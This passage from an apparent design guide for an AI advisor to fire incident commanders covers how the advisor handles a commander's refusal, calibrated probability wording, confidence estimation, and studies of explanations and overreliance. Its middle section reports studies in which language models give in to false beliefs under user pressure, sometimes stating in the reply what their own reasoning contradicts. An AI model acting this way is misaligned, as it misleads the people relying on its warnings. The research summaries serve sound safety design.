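| "No", without a reason | Objects once more, adding a fact the commander may lack |
| "No", with a claim about the facts | Checks the claim, then withdraws the advice or explains what contradicts it |
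| "No", because of priorities or facts the advisor can't check | Records its dissent, complies and offers the next best protection |
| A second "no" while someone is in danger | Complies, records its dissent and tells the safety officer |
| Any "no", followed by evidence that changes the estimate or the time left | Raises the matter again, starting with what has changed |

Repeating the same words helps only when the commander may not have heard them. After a clear refusal, repetition takes up the commander's attention without giving any reason to reconsider. If a danger remains unresolved, the advisor should alert the safety officer, who can stop unsafe acts, and tell the commander that it is doing so.

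The record should include the advice, the estimate, the time and the commander's reason for the decision. If the reason is left out, commanders may start accepting advice to protect themselves. Providers in the trauma experiment worried that going against a recommendation could have legal consequences.

### Advisors that give in

This plan assumes that the advisor stands by a correct warning when the commander rejects it, but language models often don't. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 100 false beliefs, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Another model played a user who was sure of the belief and argued for it for up to 25 turns. Excluding cases in which the tested model never gave the right answer, the models adopted the false belief in 23 to 45 cases within five turns and in 63 to 91 within 25.

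An incident commander won't argue for 25 turns, and this simulated user could never be persuaded, so the five-turn figures are more relevant. Two other results are more worrying for a command post. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic, which matters because a commander under stress may well be angry. In the three commercial models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of the collapses examined, even though the model told the user something else. A separate program could therefore compare the advisor's reasoning with its spoken reply and flag any mismatch.

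Rank adds to the pressure. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that models adopted a physician's wrong answer more readily when the physician was senior, and the commander is the most senior person at an incident. But some models resist pressure much better than others. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, 2026) tested 19 models in 1,425 simulated emergency-care encounters in which patients pressed for treatment that guidelines advise against. Two models never gave in, while rates for the others ranged up to 100%. Planners can therefore choose a firmer model, as long as they test it under pressure first.

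Instructions can also make a model firmer. In *FIGS* (2026), a prompt telling models to be factual reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model tested, but it also made most of them too cold when the user deserved support. At a fire, coldness matters less than a lost warning. However, an advisor that resists everything is also dangerous, because the commander is often right.

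Pushback can improve a model's answer if the model has room to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions, then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When one model's replies were limited to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. After the challenge, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points under the shorter limit, which could be chance, and rose by 5.7 points under the longer one.

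Lee gives a rule for when such a challenge helps. If c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, the challenge raises accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy is below

c / (c + k).

For the long replies, the break-even point is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. The model started below that, at 66%, so its accuracy rose. An advisor that was right 90% of the time, and that corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the same rates, would lose about eight points each time the commander asked whether it was sure. On an easier set of science questions, the same model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, which raised the break-even point to 93%. Planners therefore need to measure both rates on their own kind of incident.

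A 50-word spoken reply is shorter than Lee's 96-token limit. An advisor that did all its reasoning in that reply would be working under the conditions in which pushback helped least. The length limit should therefore apply only to what the commander hears, and the advisor should recheck its warning silently and at length before replying.

The recheck also needs fresh data. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that small models giving short answers corrected almost none of their errors when the user only asked again or objected, but they often adopted whatever answer the user supplied, right or wrong. On one set of questions, a retrieved sentence containing the correct answer repaired 67% to 76% of the stubborn errors, while a sentence without it repaired at most 12%. If the commander says the wind hasn't moved, the advisor should read the wind sensors again rather than treat the remark as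 a measurement.

### After the commander says no

At 14:09 the commander does say that: the crew stays, because the wind hasn't moved. The advisor checks. The sensor at the warehouse agrees with the commander, but a weather station upwind recorded a shift at 14:07, and the estimate is still 50%. The advisor replies in 38 words:

> I disagree and advise against staying. The wind here is steady, but it turned at the upwind station at 14:07. Smoke still has a 50% chance of reaching the eastern crew at 14:25. I will update you at 14:11 and need your decision by 14:13.

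The reply states what the commander got right as a plain fact rather than a compliment. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) includes a similar medical case, in which a model respected the user's experience but kept its diagnosis and didn't apologise.

The commander refuses again, this time because the crew is bringing out a trapped worker. The advisor can't weigh that life against the crew's risk, and it had no way of knowing about the worker. It stops arguing for withdrawal:

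> Understood, the eastern crew stays. I am telling the safety officer and logging my objection. I recommend breathing apparatus now. If you decide to withdraw the crew after 14:16, they cannot get fully clear by 14:25. I will update you at 14:13.

The new time, 14:16, is the old deadline without the three-minute margin. If the upwind station's reading swings back at 14:12, the advisor should report that immediately, since the commander may be about to pull the crew out unnecessarily.

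## Stating uncertainty in a few words

While the commander and the advisor disagree about the eastern crew, the advisor keeps putting the chance of smoke at 50%. The commander can sensibly weigh that figure against a trapped worker's life only if smoke arrives about half the times the advisor says 50%.

### Keeping score

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If a well-calibrated advisor gives 20 warnings at 70%, about 14 should come true. One batch of 20 proves little, because luck alone will often produce anything from 10 to 18, so planners need to keep score over many drills and incidents. Suppose the warehouse advisor has this record:

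| Stated chance | Warnings | Should come true | Came true | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 6 | 12% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 9 | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 6 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 10 | 50% |

The advisor's low figures are about right, but its high ones are too high. Either shortfall in the last two rows could be chance on its own, but a well-calibrated advisor would fall that far short across both rows less than 1% of the time.

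The error matters only when it changes the decision. A stated 50% is above the planners' 40% threshold, so the advisor recommends withdrawal. If smoke follows only 30% of those warnings, the commander gives up 40 points to avoid an expected loss of 30. The 70% warnings are just as far off, but they do no harm here because the true rate of 50% also justifies leaving. If an underconfident advisor says 30% when the true rate is 50%, the crew stays and faces an expected loss of 50 points, when it would have lost 40 by leaving.

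Researchers often summarise such a record as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of warnings. Here it is

(50 × 2 + 30 × 0 + 20 × 20 + 20 × 20) / 120 = 7.5 percentage points.

An advisor with low calibration error can still be useless. If smoke reaches the crew at 30% of fires, an advisor that gives 30% at every fire is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide which crew to move. It also needs discrimination, which means giving higher figures for the fires where smoke does reach the crew. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

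### Words and numbers

American intelligence agencies have tried to standardise words for probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, issued *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. It requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Chance |
|---|---|---|
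| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the 14:00 forecast of a 30% chance of smoke is described as "unlikely". A 44% chance would get the same word, although at 44% the advisor should recommend withdrawal. The scale is too coarse for this decision even if everyone has memorized it.

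Most people don't take probability words to mean what the official scale says they mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to the full table or a pop-up box helped much less. People did worst on "unlikely", the word that a 30% forecast would get.

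Training commanders on the scale may not solve this. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters who had learned to attach numbers to phrases still varied widely when the context changed. Organisations also define the same words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% at NATO and 66–100% at the UN's climate panel, so crews from two agencies could interpret the same word differently even if each applied its own scale correctly.

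"Likely" and "probable" are better than vaguer words such as "possible" and "might". In a survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers agreed fairly well on what the first two meant, but not on the vaguer ones. The policy officers, who read intelligence reports, consistently assigned the words lower probabilities than the analysts, who write the reports. A commander could likewise take a phrase to mean less danger than the advisor's designers intended.

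Words don't make an estimate sound more exact than it is. "30%" suggests that the advisor could tell a 30% risk from a 28% one, which no record of 20 or 30 warnings could establish. Words are also easy to say and understand. But a commander can compare a number with the level of risk at which withdrawal becomes worthwhile, and planners can score it afterwards, which they can't do with "might".

*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) summarises weather forecast experiments in which figures such as "30% chance" helped non-experts tell when they needed to take precautions and raised their trust in the forecast. The benefit did not depend on higher education. In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, people given a recommendation did no better than those given a plain forecast, and adding a recommendation to a probability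 brought no further gain. In *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people understood the likelihood of a tornado better when the warning included probabilities than when it only outlined an area.

Understanding that an event is unlikely can also make people less willing to act on a warning about it. Taylor (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, showed 550 UK residents three severe-weather warnings. Participants who were told both the likelihood and the severity were least concerned by the warning of an unlikely but severe event, trusted it least and were least inclined to take precautions. The smoke forecast at 14:00 is a warning of this type, so the commander may be slow to prepare for it.

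Numbers can also take the form of ranges or frequencies.

| Form | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Smoke is unlikely" | Doesn't sound too exact | People read it differently |
| Single number | "30% chance of smoke" | Easy to compare with a threshold | Sounds more exact than it is |
| Range | "20 to 45% chance of smoke" | Shows how firm the estimate is | May leave the decision open |
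| Frequency | "Smoke follows 3 in 10 forecasts like this" | Makes clear what the number counts | Takes longer to say |

Ranges work well in print. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites an experiment with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges, with or without words, conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone. But in a spoken warning, "20 to 45%" takes longer to say than a single number and spans the 40% threshold. A single round number is better for speech, with the range shown on the map. Since "thirty" and "thirteen" sound alike over a bad radio, the advisor should say 30% as "three zero percent".

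### Where an AI's confidence comes from

The 30% for smoke should come from a weather model whose track record planners can check. A language model's own confidence matters when the advisor interprets something, such as a radio transcript that may mean the loading dock is empty. There are four main ways to get this confidence estimate.

The simplest way to learn how sure a model is is to ask it, but models seem to do worst when they answer with a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model facing questions it should have been unsure about wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it rated its confidence with a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on hard ten-choice questions, of which they answered only 16% to 29% correctly. Their average stated confidence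 was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Stronger models would get more of those questions right, but the test shows that a high confidence figure can mean little when the questions are too hard for the model.

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted that choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The same pattern appeared in four models that reason at length before answering. On one set of questions, Google's Gemma 4 rated its confidence 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time. So when an advisor says it is 90%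 sure the dock is empty, the commander may mainly be learning that the advisor will stick to that answer.

This weakness may come from how models are trained. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), researchers trained a model to express uncertainty that matched its internal confidence, and it learned to do so about equally well in numbers and in words. But that internal confidence may still be inaccurate.

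A second method is to read the probabilities the model computes for each next token while writing its answer. If the choice is "empty" or "occupied", software can compare the probabilities of the two words. For a longer answer, it can ask the model whether the answer is true or false and read the probability of "true". The software can then correct for overconfidence with a number fitted to earlier questions. If there are two options and the number is 2, for example, the software takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 9 to 1 (90%) become 3 to 1 (75%).

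In Kumaran's tests on models without lengthy reasoning, corrected token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than numerical ratings did, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68, though 0.62 is still poor. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so a fire service that wants to use this method has to check that a model does before buying it.

The third method, sampling, puts the same question to the model several times and counts how many answers agree in meaning. It works with any model but takes extra computing. If nine of ten runs read the transcript as "dock empty", the advisor has a rough measure of the model's confidence in that reading. But all ten runs use the same transcript, so the 90% measures only the model's consistency and can't show whether the transcript is out of date.

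Conformal prediction, the fourth method, uses past errors to put a range around a forecast. Suppose the advisor has 99 past forecasts of when smoke would arrive, all from similar fires where it did arrive. The software ranks their errors from smallest to largest. For a range that should contain the true arrival time 90% of the time, it takes the 90th error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is five minutes, a forecast of 14:25 becomes "between 14:20 and 14:30". The 90% guarantee applies to any model, because a worse model gets a wider range. But it holds only on average over many fires, and only if the next fire resembles the earlier ones. A solvent fire in a new type of building might not. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the smoke is to arrive at all.

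Planners should compare the figures from any method with what happened in their own drills. If warnings given at 50% prove true only 30% of the time, as in the record above, planners could have the software report 30% instead. They would need more than 20 warnings to justify that change, because 6 true warnings out of 20 are compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

### What people do with stated confidence

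Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well a model's answer conveys its confidence to the reader. They used token probabilities to measure the confidence of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). In the main experiments, 301 people each read 40 of the models' answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the models' probabilities.

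The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

The researchers then varied the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each version came in three lengths. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty in about nine words. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could be due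 to chance. For a fire service, this is another reason to keep warnings short, since extra words may make a doubtful warning sound more reliable.

When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated, and people were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. A commander who doubts the advisor can look at the smoke or call the crew, so matched wording might help more at a fire. The models in the study are now old, but people's preference for longer explanations may not have changed.

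Newer experiments are less encouraging about confidence displays. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, a combination of these or nothing extra. The displays had small effects on trust, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Among people who saw a confidence display, learning that the answer was right raised trust by 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and learning that it was wrong lowered trust by 1.42. Each person saw only one answer and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured people's impressions, not whether they would rely on the answer.

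The researchers' interviews with eight AI users are more useful for wording a warning. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked. People could read "30% confidence" in all these ways, so an advisor should say what the number refers to, for example "30% chance of smoke over the crew".

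Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight hard medical questions, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. People were right 65.7% of the time with no display of uncertainty, 61.7% with one score for the whole answer, 64.6% with a score for each reasoning step, and 64.8% with shading on uncertain words. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, and scoring each step made them check the AI's links less and search the web less. A display meant to encourage caution can evidently reduce it, perhaps because people feel that the software has done the checking.

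Professionals may also relax when an AI sounds sure. Of the 45 medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. One found that showing it improved diagnosis overall, but that clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

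People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated AI if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right by looking only at its confidence, and were told after each of 50 trials whether it was. With an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. Among people whose AI was more often right when it sounded less sure, 44% never really learned the pattern. A commander won't see 50 smoke warnings in a year, so most of this learning has to happen in drills. Commanders also have to relearn if a software update changes the advisor's calibration.

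Designers could instead adjust the figures to suit the listener. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions after researchers added a correction based on prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities. Adjusting figures this way seems unwise at a fire, because the commander, the deputy and the log might end up with different figures for the same smoke. A commander who had learned to correct for the advisor would also be correcting figures that had already been adjusted.

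### Missing data, conflicting sources and chance

An advisor can arrive at a 30% forecast for different reasons, and the commander's best response depends on the reason. ODNI requires analysts to note the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, the signs that would change their judgment. The advisor can do the same in a few words.

| What the advisor says | In the warehouse fire | What the commander can do |
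|---|---|---|
| "Data are missing" | The upwind station will not report until 14:07 | Wait for the report if time allows, or send someone to look |
| "Sources conflict" | One wind sensor shows a shift and another does not | Have someone check which is right |
| "The outcome is a matter of chance" | Gusts around the building could carry the smoke either way | Prepare or decide now, because waiting will not help |

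A commander can calculate the value of waiting for missing data. Suppose the 14:07 report will move the estimate to either 50% or 10%. The two must be equally likely, because they must average to the present 30%. If the commander must decide at 14:00, the crew stays, with an expected loss of 30 points. If the commander waits, there is an even chance of withdrawing with a loss of 40 and an even chance of staying with an expected loss of 10, which averages 25. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by five points, as long as the new estimate arrives before the latest useful time of 14:10. If the smoke depends on gusts that nobody can predict, the estimate will still be 30% at 14:08, and waiting will not reduce the expected loss.

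When sources conflict, an average can hide the conflict. Suppose the chance of smoke is 60% if one sensor is right and close to zero if the other is, and the advisor has no reason to prefer either. The average is about 30%, but the crew is either in serious danger or in almost none. One firefighter with a view of the smoke might find out which sensor is right in a minute, but the commander will only think of sending one if the advisor mentions the conflict.

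### When an estimate expires

An estimate also needs an expiry time, after which nobody should rely on it. The 14:00 forecast expires at 14:08, by which time the advisor should have updated it with the new wind report. If the station fails and no update comes, a commander who remembers "30%" may take the silence to mean nothing has changed. At 14:08, the advisor should announce that it has no current estimate, give the old figure with its time, and repeat the deadline for the decision. The map should grey out the old number.

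Promising an update can do harm if the update will come too late. "Firmer estimate at 14:12" would encourage the commander to wait beyond 14:10 and use up the margin for getting the crew out. In that case the advisor should say that it expects no better estimate before the commander has to decide. It should also report early if a sign it has been watching for appears, such as the wind turning at the upwind station at 14:04.

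A vague warning at 14:00 can become a usable one in a few steps.

| Warning | What the change adds |
|---|---|
| "There may be some possibility of a wind change." | |
| "Smoke may reach the east crew." | The harm, and who is in danger |
| "Smoke may reach the east crew at 14:25." | The time |
| "30% chance of smoke over the east crew at 14:25." | A figure that people can compare and check |
| "30% chance of smoke over the east crew at 14:25; firmer estimate at 14:08." | When the figure expires and what will replace it |

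The last version takes about seven seconds to say. That leaves time within the 20-second limit to add the reason, "upwind station reports at 14:07", so the commander knows this uncertainty is worth waiting out.

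## Whether to add an explanation

When the advisor recommends withdrawing the eastern crew at 14:08, it can also give its reasons. The reasons might expose a mistake. If the advisor cites a wind station that the commander knows is broken, the commander can reject the advice. But listening to reasons takes time that the crew may need to get out, and a fluent explanation can make bad advice more convincing.

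An explanation is useful if it makes people more likely to follow right advice or less likely to follow wrong advice. If it makes them follow right and wrong advice alike more often, it has only made the advisor more persuasive.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested how time pressure changes how people use AI advice in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online volunteers played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, the volunteer saw its symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to find the medicine that accounted for the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It always explained its recommendation by giving an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine.

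Some people saw the advice along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the larger experiment, with 316 people, some had no timer and others had a countdown that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

| | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock | Score, clock |
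|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% | 76% |
| No AI | 86 | 44 | | | 51% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice before answering followed more bad advice than people who answered first, but they finished each puzzle 14 seconds sooner and scored about as well. When most advice is good, copying it quickly can make up for the errors this introduces, but it isn't worth the risk if one of those errors could kill someone.

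An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Each person alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56% under time pressure, which could be chance. People kept hurrying in untimed blocks that followed timed ones, which made the effect of time pressure harder to measure. If commanders do the same, they may keep rushing decisions after a crisis has passed.

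Time pressure didn't affect everyone in the same way. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less, and found that most people stayed in the same group in both halves of the session. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised the heavier reliers' accuracy from 55% to 70%. The others did about as well when they saw the advice first, and they were faster. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a fire service could choose the order to suit each commander.

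Answering before seeing the advice can also make people reluctant to change their answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people who had less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually relied on it less. That protects them from wrong advice, but they also miss correct advice. A commander who has already announced a decision over the radio may be even less willing to change it.

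The early notice about the smoke lets the commander make a judgement first, and the advisor could use the same order for the river outfall. At 14:20 it has six minutes for a reply, so it can show the basin level and expected overflow, let the commander choose, and then give its recommendation. If a firefighter's motion sensor stops detecting movement, the advice should come first.

### Other kinds of pressure

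Professionals also rely more on an AI when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Someone who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's 40% would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

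The researchers also counted how often a wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon a right judgement, meaning one on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in DNA sequencing. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each case. Those estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though with so few cases the difference is uncertain.

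Across all the images, the AI's help reduced the average error, but it made 38 right judgements wrong and corrected only 29 wrong ones. A commander's decisions also depend on thresholds, such as the planners' 40% for withdrawing the crew, so an advisor could improve the commander's estimates on average and still cause more wrong decisions than it prevents.

The pathologists always saw an explanation with the AI's estimate, so Rosbach and colleagues couldn't measure the explanation's effect. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the explanation. They had 302 crowdworkers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people can do only slightly better than chance. The workers judged each review, saw the AI's verdict, which was right half the time, and then gave a final answer. One group got no explanation, another saw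 the telling words highlighted, and a third read a reason written by ChatGPT. Every worker worked under three pay schemes: a bonus for each right answer, the same bonus with a larger penalty for each wrong one, and a bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds.

Under the plain bonus, the written reasons helped people accept right advice and resist wrong advice. The deadline removed both benefits, and the penalty weakened them. People who saw highlighting accepted more right advice under the penalty than under the plain bonus, and were no easier to mislead. But they accepted no more of it than people who got no explanation under the plain bonus. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement, while the deadline made them finish in about 20 seconds, although they had 30.

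These results are hard to turn into a rule. The paper's statistical model links explanations in general with less resistance to wrong advice, but written reasons produced gains under the plain bonus. Commanders also face deadlines and serious consequences for error at the same time, a combination Haduong and Smith did not test. The clearest lesson is that an explanation that helps in an unhurried trial may not help under a deadline.

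### How long an explanation takes

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people spend on different explanations. 283 online participants predicted from a table of grades and personal details whether a student would drop out of university, then saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. Compared with seeing a suggestion alone, they took 1.9 times as long over the second choice when the important details were highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a paragraph of text, although all three explanations contained the same information.

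The baseline was only about four seconds, so the three formats took roughly 8, 13 and 16 seconds. Multiplying the commander's three minutes by four would therefore be a mistake. For a spoken alert, word count is a better guide, since a 15-word reason adds six seconds. The comparison between formats is also imperfect, because the researchers tested the chart and the text in a second round, with a different AI from the one used for highlighting and for no explanation.

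People often skimmed the explanations. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the second choice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of people missed it. The AI agreed with everybody's first choice in that case, which probably gave them little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long over the second choice when the AI agreed with them.

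The slower formats were also more persuasive. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5 and a chart by 4.9, though both estimates are very imprecise. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Experienced users were better at telling the two apart, switching in 51% and 37% of cases, but they also rejected much of the right advice.

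### Persuading without informing

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate gain, but better than people who received the advice alone by only 0.09. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that 0.09 difference would be about 1.4 points.

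The true gain may be even smaller. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, it was 0.05, which could be due to chance, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The studies mostly tested older kinds, such as highlighted factors and similar past cases, so the review doesn't show whether explanations written by a language model work better.

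Two newer experiments tested such prose and found little benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Participants saw a language model's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People who read the neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The measured delay excludes most of the reading time, because the researchers started timing only once the full text had appeared.

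The other experiment, reported by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, used real decisions. It involved 228 evaluators who made 3,002 decisions on 48 entries to a contest run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. Evaluators worked alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Adding the rationale made them comply more with the AI, but Lane and colleagues found no improvement in decision quality compared with the recommendation alone. Accounts differ on whether evaluators who read the rationale still did better than those working alone. The paper's abstract says they did, while a passage from the researchers in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* credits the improvement only to recommendations without explanations.

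Lane and colleagues also warn that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject unconventional entries with high potential. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a weaker source because it is a consultancy's summary, reports that the rationales were most persuasive when the AI advised rejection. Rejecting a contest entry feels safe because nobody sees what it would have become. At a fire, the direction of the error matters more. Wrongly persuading the commander to withdraw the crew loses 40 of the planners' points, while wrongly persuading the commander that the crew can stay could lose 100. An advisor should therefore be especially sparing with eloquent reasons for an all-clear.

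An explanation may both help and harm the person who reads it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help. Seeing how the AI reached its answer was directly associated with adopting fewer of its wrong recommendations. But it also made people think the AI was more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with adopting more wrong recommendations. The experiment randomized the explanations but not the beliefs, so its evidence about what the beliefs caused is weaker. The shift in responsibility is worrying at an incident, because the decision belongs to the commander however good the advisor's reasons sound.

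### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Supporters of explanations can fairly reply that most of these experiments used explanations that made the answer no easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people overrely on an AI because checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, since a hard maze takes a long time to solve but a marked route is quick to follow. People overrelied more when an explanation was harder to follow and less when a right answer paid more.

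The argument has the same form as the rule for interrupting the commander. Let e be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the share of wrong advice that a check would catch, L the loss that catching it avoids, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

e × d × L > k.

A good explanation shows the commander where to look, so that checking the advice takes little time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the advice to withdraw is based on a faulty wind sensor, a check would catch 80% of such faults, and a needless withdrawal loses 40 points. The check is then worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 40 = 3.2 points. If a minute of the commander's attention is worth 5 points, spending three minutes on the wind data uses 15 points, and the commander is right to skip it. A 20-second look at a camera beside the sensor uses 1.7 points, so it is worth doing.

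The formula also shows how an explanation can discourage the check it is meant to make easier. If a polished explanation convinces the commander that the advisor is wrong only 2% of the time, the check seems to be worth just 0.64 points, and even a 20-second look no longer seems worthwhile. An explanation meant to make checking easier may therefore need to be plain enough that it doesn't also raise trust.

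Evidence from other tasks fits the argument but doesn't prove it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test with visual puzzles in which people infer the missing panel in a pattern. The questions for both tasks were chosen so that the AI was right 60% of the time. On the verbal questions, people who read a language model's explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They followed more of its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). About 16 of the 24 percentage points gained came from following right answers and 8 from correcting wrong ones.

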